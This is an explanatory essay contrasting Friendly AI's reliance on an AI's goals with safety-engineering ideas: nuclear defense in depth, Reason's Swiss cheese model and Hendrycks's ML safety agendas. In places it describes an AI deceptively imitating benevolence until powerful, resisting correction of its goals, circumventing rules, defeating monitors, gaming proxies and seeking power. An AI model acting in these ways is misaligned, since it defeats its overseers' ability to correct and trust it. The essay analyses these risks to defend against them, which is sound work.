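# Safety-engineering critiques of relying on an AI's goals alone

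## The view under criticism: safety must come from what the AI wants

Friendly AI is a programme for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe by giving it goals that are good for people and stay good as the AI improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began it in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the programme's best-known statements, at their bluntest, imply that safety must come from what the AI wants and that restraints around the AI add little or nothing. This view can be called "motivation-only safety". Its critics draw on safety engineering, the study of why aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have accidents. They object that no competent engineer would let the safety of a dangerous machine rest on a single part, and that an AI's goals are a part like any other.

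The view assumes an AI that plans, and "wanting" in this sense implies no feelings. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) introduces goals with a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers the house towards 73. A planning mind also steers, but it uses a model. It represents the world as it is and as it should be, predicts where each available action would lead, and takes the action whose predicted result is closest to the world as it should be. Its goal is the criterion it uses to choose. Knowledge and intelligence improve its predictions equally well whether that criterion is good or terrible.

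Researchers now use "alignment" to mean making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers, or people in general, intend. Friendly AI is an early and very demanding version of alignment, because Yudkowsky wanted goals that would hold in a mind far more intelligent than a human's.

### Self-improvement and hard takeoff

An AI that can do AI research can improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. They granted that the returns may shrink, because the easy improvements come first, but they still expected the process to go fast. They argued that by the time somebody writes the software, there may be enough spare hardware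 to run it at high speed and in many copies.

Hard takeoff is the fast version of this scenario. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary defines it as a mind going from human-level intelligence or less to superintelligence within days or hours. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed for a longer timescale. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window. He wrote that a takeoff of two years would still support his argument.

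Readers objected in the comments under that post. One noted that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Another pointed out that a program which learns to optimise its own loops has improved itself in one limited way and may then be stuck. Both objections matter for restraints. If the takeoff is slow or stalls, people can see the AI misbehave and respond, and a restraint that holds for six months gives them six months to do so.

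Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely case, but in 2001 he also treated it as a condition that a safe design must withstand. A careful forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought the designers of Friendly AI should follow the engineer and assume that the AI changes its own architecture quickly and without human help, that it has technology far beyond ours, that it could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, and that nobody gets to shut down the first version. On those assumptions, the first AI to pass the human level must contain no error that people cannot recover from. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He also considered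 it "conservative" to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force.

Assuming that an AI's restraints will fail resembles a safety engineer's practice of designing for the worst load. The assumption is cautious when it is used to design the AI's goals, because those goals then have to keep the AI safe on their own, but it is reckless as a reason to leave the restraints out.

### Why a rule looks like an obstacle

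In March 2011 somebody on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, asked, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The questioner was thinking of something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible but has a rule limiting it to 10,000 a day. The AI could delete the rule, build a second paperclip-maker that lacks it, make giant clips that later break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second.

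The examples are silly, but another commenter explained the serious mechanism behind them. A system that searches for ways to reach a target will, by definition, reject any plan that misses it. The system has no such reason to reject a plan that gets around a constraint, and it will choose that plan if it gets closer to the target than the alternatives do. Someone else gave the example of two businessmen under the same law, which takes half their earnings in tax. One wants money and treats the tax as a constraint to satisfy, so he finds a legal shelter abroad. The other loves paying tax because it helps his country, so he doesn't bother with shelters.

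The people who write an AI's rules have to foresee every way around them, because the AI needs to find only one. This gets harder as AIs become more capable, since a much more capable AI can find ways that no human could have predicted. Proponents of this view therefore recommend building an AI that doesn't want to break the rules.

Some participants in the thread disagreed. One kept asking why a limit should be weaker than a goal, when a programmer could write the limit into the goal. Another suggested rewarding the AI for each paperclip up to ten a day, so that the eleventh would be worth nothing to it, but suspected that the AI would still wipe out all life to protect its future quota. The defenders agreed that a limit inside the goal would be sturdier. But such a limit is part of what the AI wants rather than a separate failsafe, and the Friendly AI argument already concludes that safety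 must come from what the AI wants.

Another commenter objected to the standard of proof. This commenter conceded that no safeguard brings the risk to zero, but argued that safeguards should be judged by whether they raise or lower the probability of disaster, and by how much. Well-designed ones, in this view, could lower it substantially. Someone else guessed that failsafes mostly make people feel safer than they are. Engineering critics agree with the first commenter that the change in probability is what matters.

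### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky had made his case against piling up safeguards ten years earlier, in section 4.7 of *Creating Friendly AI*, "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude". He begins with old stories about wishes that go wrong. In the "diabolic" kind, the djinn or devil has wishes of its own and picks whichever reading of the words suits it. In the "golemic" kind, the servant doesn't understand the wish, like a golem that polishes dishes until they are paper-thin. He complains that much of the non-technical debate about AI consists of wording the wish ever more carefully, with subclauses for each special case.

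Yudkowsky thinks this effort is misdirected. People who decide to cross a street do not worry that they might take "crossing" to mean paving it over. A wish that a mind forms for itself comes with context and common sense that a wish put into words lacks. So he thinks the job is to build a mind that forms, on its own, the wishes an idealised altruistic human would form. He calls this unity of will.

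The adversarial attitude is the opposite, a habit of treating an AI like a person suspected of plotting rebellion. Designers with this habit add layers of safeguards against events that would come long after the AI had begun to go wrong. "That's not where the battle is won," Yudkowsky writes. He holds that an AI's makers have already lost once it stops wanting to be Friendly.

He argues that a safeguard that responds to the AI's hostile moves acts late, and that in a hard takeoff people are hopelessly outmatched by then. He also argues that an AI that can rewrite its own code can remove anything its programmers added, so a feature lasts only if the AI would restore it after losing it.

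He also thinks that enforcement breeds more enforcement. Suppose the programmers insist on one feature that the rest of the AI's thinking treats as a mistake. They need an inhibition to protect the feature, then a further inhibition to protect the first, then more of them to cut off any line of thought that might expose the mistake, until every gain in the AI's ability looks like a threat. Yudkowsky's name for this is the Adversarial Swamp. (He has no quarrel with safeguards that the AI itself agrees to and helps to build.)

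The swamp argument is strongest against rules inside the AI's own mind. It is much weaker against a locked door or a second machine that watches the first, because neither has to survive the AI's examination of its own code. The case against outside measures depends mostly on the timing argument, which in turn depends heavily on the hard takeoff.

### Goals that protect themselves

If safety depends entirely on an AI's goals, a self-modifying AI that changed its goals would be a disaster. In 2001, Yudkowsky answered the question of how to prevent this with "You don't!" He wrote that Gandhi could have become evil but never did, because becoming evil looked bad by Gandhi's own standards. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't now want people to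 die. In the same way, they argued, most AIs that can correctly foresee the results of changing themselves should refuse changes to their goals. They concluded that the problem is to find, among the enormous number of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to create "an extra conscience module" that holds the AI back despite its preferences.

Proponents of this view had a further reason for relying on goals. Nobody could have inspected Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and determined that it would win, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Because code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly predictable, programmers may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do even where they can guarantee nothing about the outcome. An AI whose tactic fails can try another, but a corrupted goal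 is harder to undo, and the AI may have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic error.

Even if each of a million changes had only an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that the goals would survive all of them would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky wanted techniques that would keep the goals intact through a billion changes.

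The stability that protects good goals also protects bad ones. An AI with bad goals would refuse a pill that corrected them, just as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill. Yudkowsky expected roughly this to happen by default. Researchers with shallow insight would build an AI whose values drifted as it improved itself haphazardly, until it became clever enough to preserve its goals reliably and they became permanent. Good behavior early on would be weak evidence of good goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, to keep its makers from destroying it before it achieved its goals.

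### What a safety engineer objects to

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two approaches capability control and motivation selection. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* explains, capability control restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection influences what it wants to do. Yudkowsky later gave priority to what the AI wants. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky (2017) supported measures such as denying the AI access to the internet only as backstops, and advised designers to think at first as if no such measures existed.

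A suspension bridge can illustrate the engineering terms used here. J.M. Porup, writing about software security, observes that if one suspension cable on the Golden Gate Bridge snaps, the bridge stays up because civil engineers build in redundancy, while one bungled line of code can break the security of an entire operating system. A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. A bridge still standing with several snapped cables is in such a state, because it could collapse in a storm at rush hour. A safeguard, or layer, is any measure that can prevent, detect or limit the harm, such as spare cables, inspections, a weight limit or a barrier that closes the road. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone is enough to cause the loss, such as a cable that holds up the whole deck by itself.

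In safety-engineering terms, relying on an AI's goals alone makes them a single point of failure. Defenders of this approach can answer that the weakness is unavoidable, because no other safeguard would hold against a superintelligence.

Critics argue that any part can fail, so several imperfect safeguards may protect people better than one part that has to be perfect. James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents rests on this idea. The safeguards help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, so anyone who relies on them has to look for weaknesses they share with each other or with the AI's goals. Critics also argue that safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and procedures, as Nancy Leveson holds in her accident model STAMP, so an AI with excellent goals can still contribute to a disaster.

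## The redundancy argument: many imperfect layers instead of one perfect one

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that a loss occurs only if all of them fail. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) traces the idea to military strategy. A country protecting its capital divides its budget among early warning, allies, diplomacy and an army. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The engineers have since written down what each safeguard is for and what should happen when it fails.

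### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A typical water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel, the cladding around the fuel, the walls of the cooling system and the containment around the whole reactor. These barriers can melt or crack. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how engineers added levels of protection around them. At first there were three levels. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 led engineers to plan for accidents in which a whole set of backup systems fails at once. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to weak regulators, poor safety culture and emergency planning outside the plant. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) dates the first description of the present five levels to a 1988 report by the same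 group.

Each level takes over when the one before it fails:

- **Level 1** keeps the plant running normally. Engineers choose a suitable site and proven materials, leave wide margins in the design, and train the operators well.
- **Level 2** catches the deviations that happen anyway. If pressure or temperature drifts, automatic controls bring it back before the reactor reaches its protection limits. Inspections and periodic tests look for wear.
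- **Level 3** deals with accidents that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe. Separate safety systems start up, with the particular aim of preventing damage to the core.
- **Level 4** deals with accidents worse than the designers planned for. Operators may have to improvise, for example by cooling the plant with any fresh water they can find. Their most important task is to keep the containment intact.
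- **Level 5** begins when a significant amount of radioactive material escapes. The authorities measure people's exposure, tell them to shelter or leave, and control what they eat.

The advisers attach strict rules to this scheme. Prevention takes priority because engineers can predict a plant's behavior best while it is close to normal. An operator may not keep a reactor running without one element of the defenses just because the others still work. Nobody may use Level 4 to excuse bad design at the earlier levels. The advisers also consider dismissing the evacuation plans inconsistent with defense in depth, even if everyone expects the first four levels to succeed.

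That last rule conflicts with relying on an AI's motivation alone for safety. Yudkowsky held that an AI's makers have already lost once the AI stops wanting to be Friendly. Nuclear engineers also regard a core meltdown as a terrible failure of prevention, but they still want a containment building around the reactor and buses ready to evacuate the next town.

The later levels need time to work, though. Studies of severe reactor accidents found that in most cases a substantial period passes between the event that starts the accident and the point where the core can't be saved, which gives operators time to respond. In a hard takeoff, the people overseeing an AI might have no such time, so the nuclear precedent applies only if an AI disaster would unfold slowly enough for somebody to respond.

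The 2011 accidents at Fukushima were the worst recent test of defense in depth, and the nuclear industry still judges the scheme sound. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, who work for the French power company EDF, concluded that the accidents raised many questions about nuclear safety but confirmed the scheme's merits. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels to check whether a plant's defenses are complete.

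Chemical engineers use a more numerical method called layers of protection analysis. They take one accident scenario, such as a tank that overheats because its cooling fails, and estimate how often the cooling will fail. Then they multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The tank would then burst about once in a million years. If that is too often, the engineers add or improve a layer. They count a safeguard only if it works independently of the original fault and of the other safeguards, so they would not count an alarm that reads the same broken sensor as the cooling controls.

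### Reason's Swiss cheese model

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, asked why systems with so many safeguards still had disasters. He discussed several from the 1980s, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and Chernobyl, and argued that each needed several causes to coincide, none of which would have been enough by itself.

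Reason divided the human causes into two kinds. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking with an immediate effect, usually by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions whose harm may stay hidden for a long time, usually made by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. He compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with something else. An industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants had found 387 root causes, and Reason reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by the organisation and its managers.

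The picture that made Reason famous took longer to develop. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a pub in 1987, where Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a model on a napkin. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, an idea he knew from nuclear defense in depth, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. Wreathall also persuaded Reason to replace "latent failures" with "latent conditions", since a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. In his 1997 book on organisational accidents, Reason reduced the picture to hazards, defenses and losses. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a three-page article for doctors, brought the slices of cheese to a wide audience.

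Each slice in the picture represents a safeguard, and each hole represents a weakness in it. One hole rarely causes harm, because the next slice covers it. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The safeguards include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a surgeon's signature on the correct spot when patient and surgeon first meet, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

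The holes in Reason's slices of cheese open, close and move around, so an inspector who finds every slice sound on Monday can't conclude that they will be sound on Friday. Active failures are mostly brief. A nurse may skip a check one night and perform it correctly the next. Latent conditions such as an unreliable alarm or an unworkable procedure can leave a hole open for years. They also create new active failures, because tired people on an understaffed shift make more mistakes. Reason thought organisations should look for latent conditions above all, since they can find and fix these in advance, while the exact form of the next slip is very hard to predict.

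The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows how active failures and latent conditions combine. In March 1987 this British car ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people. The doors were open because of active failures by the crew. But Reason also points to latent conditions: the crew was overworked and too small, managers were pressing hard for the ship to keep to a tight schedule, and the docking facilities did not suit the ship. The unsuitable facilities and an unusually high tide that day caused the ferry to sail with its nose down. On Reason's account, each of these factors mattered and none would have sunk the ship alone. The official inquiry likewise concluded that the crew had inherited defects created by poor design and bad management.

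Reason's Swiss cheese model is a persuasive way to describe an accident, but it is weak evidence that adding layers prevents accidents, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find some latent condition behind almost any disaster. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason conceding that no decisive experiment could refute the model and saying he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. They also report a survey of health professionals who used the model regularly. Most respondents understood that closing a hole makes the system safer, but few chose adding another barrier as a way to improve it.

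### What multiplication buys

The quantitative case for more layers comes from probability theory. If *n* safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times smaller than 1 percent.

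| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One that fails 1% of the time | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent ones that each fail 10% of the time | 1 in 100 |
| Ten independent ones that each fail 10% of the time | 1 in 10 billion |
| The same ten, except that one always fails | 1 in 1 billion |
| Ten that each fail 10% of the time, but always together | 1 in 10 |

A layer that always fails has a failure probability of 1, so multiplying by it leaves the total risk unchanged. If each working layer fails one time in ten, losing one of ten layers makes the total risk ten times higher, but still tiny. With only two layers, the same loss raises the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If every layer is useless, adding more doesn't create defense in depth. Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's essay, gave the example of six children standing in a line in front of a tank.

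The nuclear advisers give another reason for layers, which may be better than the enormous ratio in Dung and Mai's example. When a plant has several independent levels, each part needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can observe how often it fails. Engineers need about 30 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a safeguard fails less than one time in ten. They need about 300 for one in a hundred and about 30 billion for one in ten billion, which is too many to run. So even if a developer built a single technique that was good enough to stand alone, nobody could establish by testing that it was.

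However, testing each layer separately shows engineers how often it fails, but not whether the layers fail together. The IAEA's advisers say that probability studies handle shared causes of failure badly, along with software reliability and the influence of the organisation.

### The argument against relying on goals alone

Dung and Mai use the term "unitary model" for the search for a single, extremely dependable safety technique. Motivation-only safety is a version of that model, and the argument against it runs as follows:

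1. A very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, so people should accept only a tiny chance that its safety fails.
2. No single technique can be relied on to keep the chance that low, and this includes any technique for giving an AI good goals.
3. Several safeguards that fail independently have a far smaller chance of all failing than any one of them has alone.
4. Developers can build safeguards that fail more or less independently of each other and of the AI's goals.
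5. Therefore developers should build several safeguards and should not rely on the AI's goals alone.

Friendly AI writers would accept that a catastrophe is possible, since their work starts from that concern. They could more easily dispute the claim that no single technique is reliable enough. Dung and Mai support this claim partly by noting that people can still trick current language models into unsafe behavior, despite a great deal of work to prevent it. Yudkowsky could answer that he wanted something much more rigorous than the training these models receive. But Dung and Mai also point out that both the people who write safety code and the physical devices that run it can fail. Even a mathematical guarantee may rest on a definition of safety that leaves out some catastrophes. Yudkowsky himself requires an AI's goals to survive a billion changes to its code, a standard so demanding that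 it is hard to believe anyone will meet it on the first attempt and know they have.

Engineers do sometimes rely heavily on a single part, such as the steel pressure vessel around a reactor core. Independent levels of defense might not be feasible if the vessel suddenly burst, so engineers concentrate on preventing that by choosing its materials carefully, adding extra design margins and inspecting it periodically. A defender of motivation-only safety could say that an AI's goals are like this vessel and deserve the same treatment. The comparison has some merit, but inspectors know much better what a crack in steel looks like than what a flaw in an AI's goals looks like, and the plant still keeps an emergency plan.

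Even a useless layer does not raise the product of the layers' failure probabilities, so any case against adding layers has to rest on their other drawbacks. OscarD notes that money and researchers are limited, and that a complicated set of defenses is harder to think through and gives the layers more ways to interfere with one another. Reason had similarly written in 1990 that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who run it. OscarD also worries that the central problem of alignment looks so hard that researchers will avoid it and build many small, less important layers instead.

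OscarD notes that further work on any one layer brings diminishing returns. A country's tenth nuclear warhead adds far more deterrence than its thousandth. Similarly, a safety team that has spent years on one technique may gain more by starting on another. Even a layer that fails can delay an attacker or raise the alarm.

A commenter under the same essay, zeshen, denied that one must choose between one strong barrier and many weak ones. Safety engineers add barriers because even a great one is rarely 100 percent effective, zeshen wrote, and this doesn't excuse making any of them weaker. OscarD replied that budgets force the choice anyway. Budgets do matter, but zeshen's description fits nuclear practice better than Dung and Mai's example does. Their example replaces one good technique with ten poor ones, whereas the nuclear rules require very high quality at Level 1 and four more levels behind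 it. An AI developer who followed the nuclear rules would therefore work as hard on the AI's goals as any Friendly AI writer and also build the other safeguards.

The redundancy argument depends on the layers failing independently. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, ten times higher than with the single technique they were supposed to improve on. Adding more safeguards does not make them independent. Nuclear engineers put backup systems in separate places so that one fire can't destroy them all, and use different designs so that one design error can't disable them all.

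Layered defenses did not help at Chernobyl, because the people running the reactor could turn them off. The plan for an electrical test required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system. As the reactor became unstable, they disabled the remaining defenses to keep the test going, so the single goal of finishing the test defeated several layers.

Reason's own theory predicts this kind of accident. He held that the higher people stand in an organisation, the more latent failures they can create, because their decisions affect the levels below. A director who cuts the maintenance budget may weaken the alarms, the backup pumps and operator training all at once. Nancy Leveson objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers, and an engineer who multiplies failure rates without checking for such decisions makes the same assumption.

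## How machine-learning safety agendas since 2021 made alignment one layer among several

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was calling for a science of "AI safety engineering" by about 2012, but his approach stayed close to Friendly AI. He and Joshua Fox rejected proposals to limit an AI's harm by constraining its behavior, and challenged researchers to build systems whose human-friendly values would provably survive self-improvement. (In other work from those years, Yampolskiy did study how to confine a dangerous AI.) He took a demanding standard of proof from engineering, but he did not yet treat an AI's values as one safeguard among several. That idea came into AI research mostly through machine-learning researchers.

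### The four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

Machine learning (ML) systems learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the work of making such systems safe into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Lead author Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, went on to write or co-write most of the texts that developed the idea.

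Machine learning weakens one of the old reasons for relying on goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought programmers might be able to guarantee what an AI was trying to do because code runs predictably. But an ML system's behavior comes from an enormous number of learned numerical weights, and nobody can identify a goal by inspecting them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system may not pursue the objective its developers wrote down. For example, it can break a task into subgoals and then prioritize them over the task itself.

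Robustness means that a system keeps working when something unusual or hostile happens. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Attackers create unusual situations on purpose, for example by altering malware until a detector lets it through. Good goals don't help much with any of this, because a car whose goal is to obey the law can still misread a sign.

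Monitoring helps people notice danger. An anomaly detector warns operators about unfamiliar inputs or behavior, but it must raise few false alarms, because people who hear too many stop paying attention. Operators also need to know when to overrule a system, so its stated confidence should be accurate. When it gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain seven times out of ten. Some dangers are hidden on purpose. For example, someone could tamper with a face-recognition lock so that it passes every test but opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Other dangers can emerge unexpectedly, much as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 picked up arithmetic as it grew larger, although nobody had specifically trained it to do sums.

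Hendrycks and colleagues expected some systems to defeat their monitors. They mention simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when watched, and Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests.

Alignment is the area closest to Friendly AI. Developers have to describe what people value, get a system to act on it, and prevent side effects such as a drive for power. They also have to deal with proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for what people want without doing what they want. In one boat-racing game, an AI earned a high score even though it went the wrong way, caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

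External safety concerns risks from an AI system's surroundings. Attackers can take over a well-behaved system through the ordinary software around it, and leaders can make terrible decisions about a system that works exactly as designed. Nuclear weapons were dependable during the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turmoil still brought the world close to catastrophe several times. The researchers proposed using ML to find and patch security holes and to help governments forecast events. Hendrycks later renamed this area "systemic safety".

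### How the areas support one another

Proxy gaming shows why the researchers wanted work on all four. Suppose developers train one neural network to judge how well outcomes fit human values, then train a second to score highly with the first. Training will push the second network towards any mistake in the first one's scoring, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a detector. Robustness research can make the judge harder to fool. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures, for example when an anomaly detector flags that the second network is behaving strangely or making false claims, so that somebody can stop it. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), written for a wider audience, concludes that "we cannot just learn a proxy for human values" and that people must also make the proxy robust to gaming by other systems.

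Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that even if alignment research succeeds and a system has good objectives, an unprecedented event could still lead it to pursue the wrong goal. Attackers could trick it or break into the software it runs on, and people would still need to watch for misuse and unexpected abilities. They conclude, "Achieving safety requires research on all four problems, not just one."

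A proponent of Friendly AI could answer that goals which fail in an unexpected situation were never good enough, and that a superintelligence with good goals would secure its own software. The first answer is fair as a definition, but it makes "good goals" cover much of what robustness research studies. The second applies only once such an AI exists, and until then its developers have to keep attackers out.

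The researchers illustrated their conclusion with a Swiss cheese picture in which the four research areas form the layers. They call the picture "highly simplified". In Reason's model, a layer is a safeguard already in place, such as the surgeon's mark on the correct knee, but a research area may or may not produce a safeguard, and a company may or may not use it. Nobody can estimate how often "robustness" fails the way engineers can estimate how often a relief valve sticks, so this version of the picture has no failure rates to multiply, and that multiplication is what makes layers look so powerful.

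They also describe the four problems as "interconnected and interdependent", which makes the multiplication even harder to justify. In their scheme, anomaly detection helps catch proxy gaming and cyberattacks and also triggers emergency responses. A new kind of behavior that the detector can't recognise would therefore open a hole in several slices at once. The picture supports the more modest conclusion that neglecting any of the four areas would be unwise, which seems right.

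Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason to distrust a single solution, even a rigorous one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. It passed peer review and stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. A proof that an AI's goals are safe might take just as long to earn trust, and competing companies may not wait. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

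### Alignment as one factor in risk

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom would have dismissed talk of human extinction. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a similar case to readers who already worried about extinction, in a series of forum posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. One of its three principles begins "Preventing catastrophes requires more than technical work" and then mentions incentives, safety culture and protocols.

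They also compared research to investment, where people avoid putting all their money on one favorite. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because investors diversify to make the outcome less variable and accept a lower average return in exchange. Someone trying to prevent extinction wants the largest possible reduction in risk, and might get it by putting all their effort into the best idea. The diminishing returns that OscarD described are a better reason to spread the effort.

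In the fifth post, Hendrycks listed criticisms of each research area, without necessarily agreeing with them. One criticism of anomaly detection, like Yudkowsky's timing argument, is that the warning may come too late to help. Hendrycks wanted detectors that give "substantial lead time" and tripwires for AIs that people do not yet consider safe. He wrote that "any serious attempt at safety must build in some mechanisms to detect failures". That is a good reason to build detectors, but it doesn't show that their warnings would come early enough.

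He also applied the idea of a single point of failure within alignment. If one AI has enough power to destroy humanity by itself, a single failure in that AI could be catastrophic. If several AIs share that power and none keeps trying to overpower the others, their failures may not coincide. He therefore wanted researchers to train AIs that avoid gaining more power than they need. He admitted that armies and companies might not want such AIs, and that some critics think the drive for power is impossible to overcome.

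Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed a formula from risk analysis to show where alignment fits:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means any source of danger, including a dangerous chemical, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. People can reduce a risk by working on any of the three factors.

| Factor | Chemical leak | Car crash | Area of AI research |
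|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Drive more slowly | Alignment |
| Exposure | Build the plant far from towns | Choose safer roads | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Wear a seatbelt | Robustness |

Systemic safety addresses all three factors. Alignment reduces the hazards that come from the model itself, such as dishonesty or power-seeking.

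Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no real system reaches zero risk, because there will always be attackers, rare events and problems nobody has thought of. They therefore reject the hope of relying on Friendly AI alone, although the formula, taken literally, allows for it. If good goals brought the hazard to zero, the product would be zero and there would be no need to reduce the other factors.

They prefer to count "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the number of nines is

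k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99 percent of the time has four. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe were 1 percent a year, civilisation would last about 100 years on average. One more nine would cut the chance to 0.1 percent a year and extend the average to about 1,000 years. Each further nine multiplies the expected lifetime by ten, so Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is worth continuing to add nines.

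This also answers the complaint that safety is all or nothing because humanity gets only one chance. A single chance can still be more or less likely to go well.

The extended version of the formula divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI. The risk then becomes infinite however small the other factors are, unless one of them is zero, and the formula can no longer help anyone choose between safeguards. Yudkowsky had asked designers to plan for this situation, in which nobody can stop the first AI.

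The safety principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika took from other industries are more practical. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, so an AI that answers customers' emails would have no access to the payroll. "Separation of duties" means that no agent can control or misuse the whole system alone. "Loose coupling" keeps the parts of a system from depending on each other too tightly, which gives people more time to react when one fails. A company can apply all of these principles without knowing its AI's goals, which makes them useful if alignment turns out to be difficult.

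Hendrycks and Mazeika also look outside the AI system, at the size of the safety team, managers who ignore warnings, and competitive pressure to cut corners. They cite Nancy Leveson for this broader view of safety.

With Woodside, they returned to the Swiss cheese model in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). This time the layers were safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. These are closer to Reason's slices, because a company can put them in place and check whether they work. Alignment is not among the five examples, but the passage is about how organisations manage safety and does not imply that alignment is unnecessary. It also contains these texts' plainest rejection of the idea of a perfect component: "safety is not achieved with a monolithic airtight solution".

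By 2024, safety engineering had its own chapter in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). The chapter teaches tools such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would happen next. One exercise based on the chapter, in Clawdemy's *Practice*, puts the student in charge of safety for an AI that reviews contracts at a law firm. The student has to pick one tool and use it to write a rule for when the firm may release the system, which doesn't require a theory of what the AI wants.

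### Who the critics had in mind

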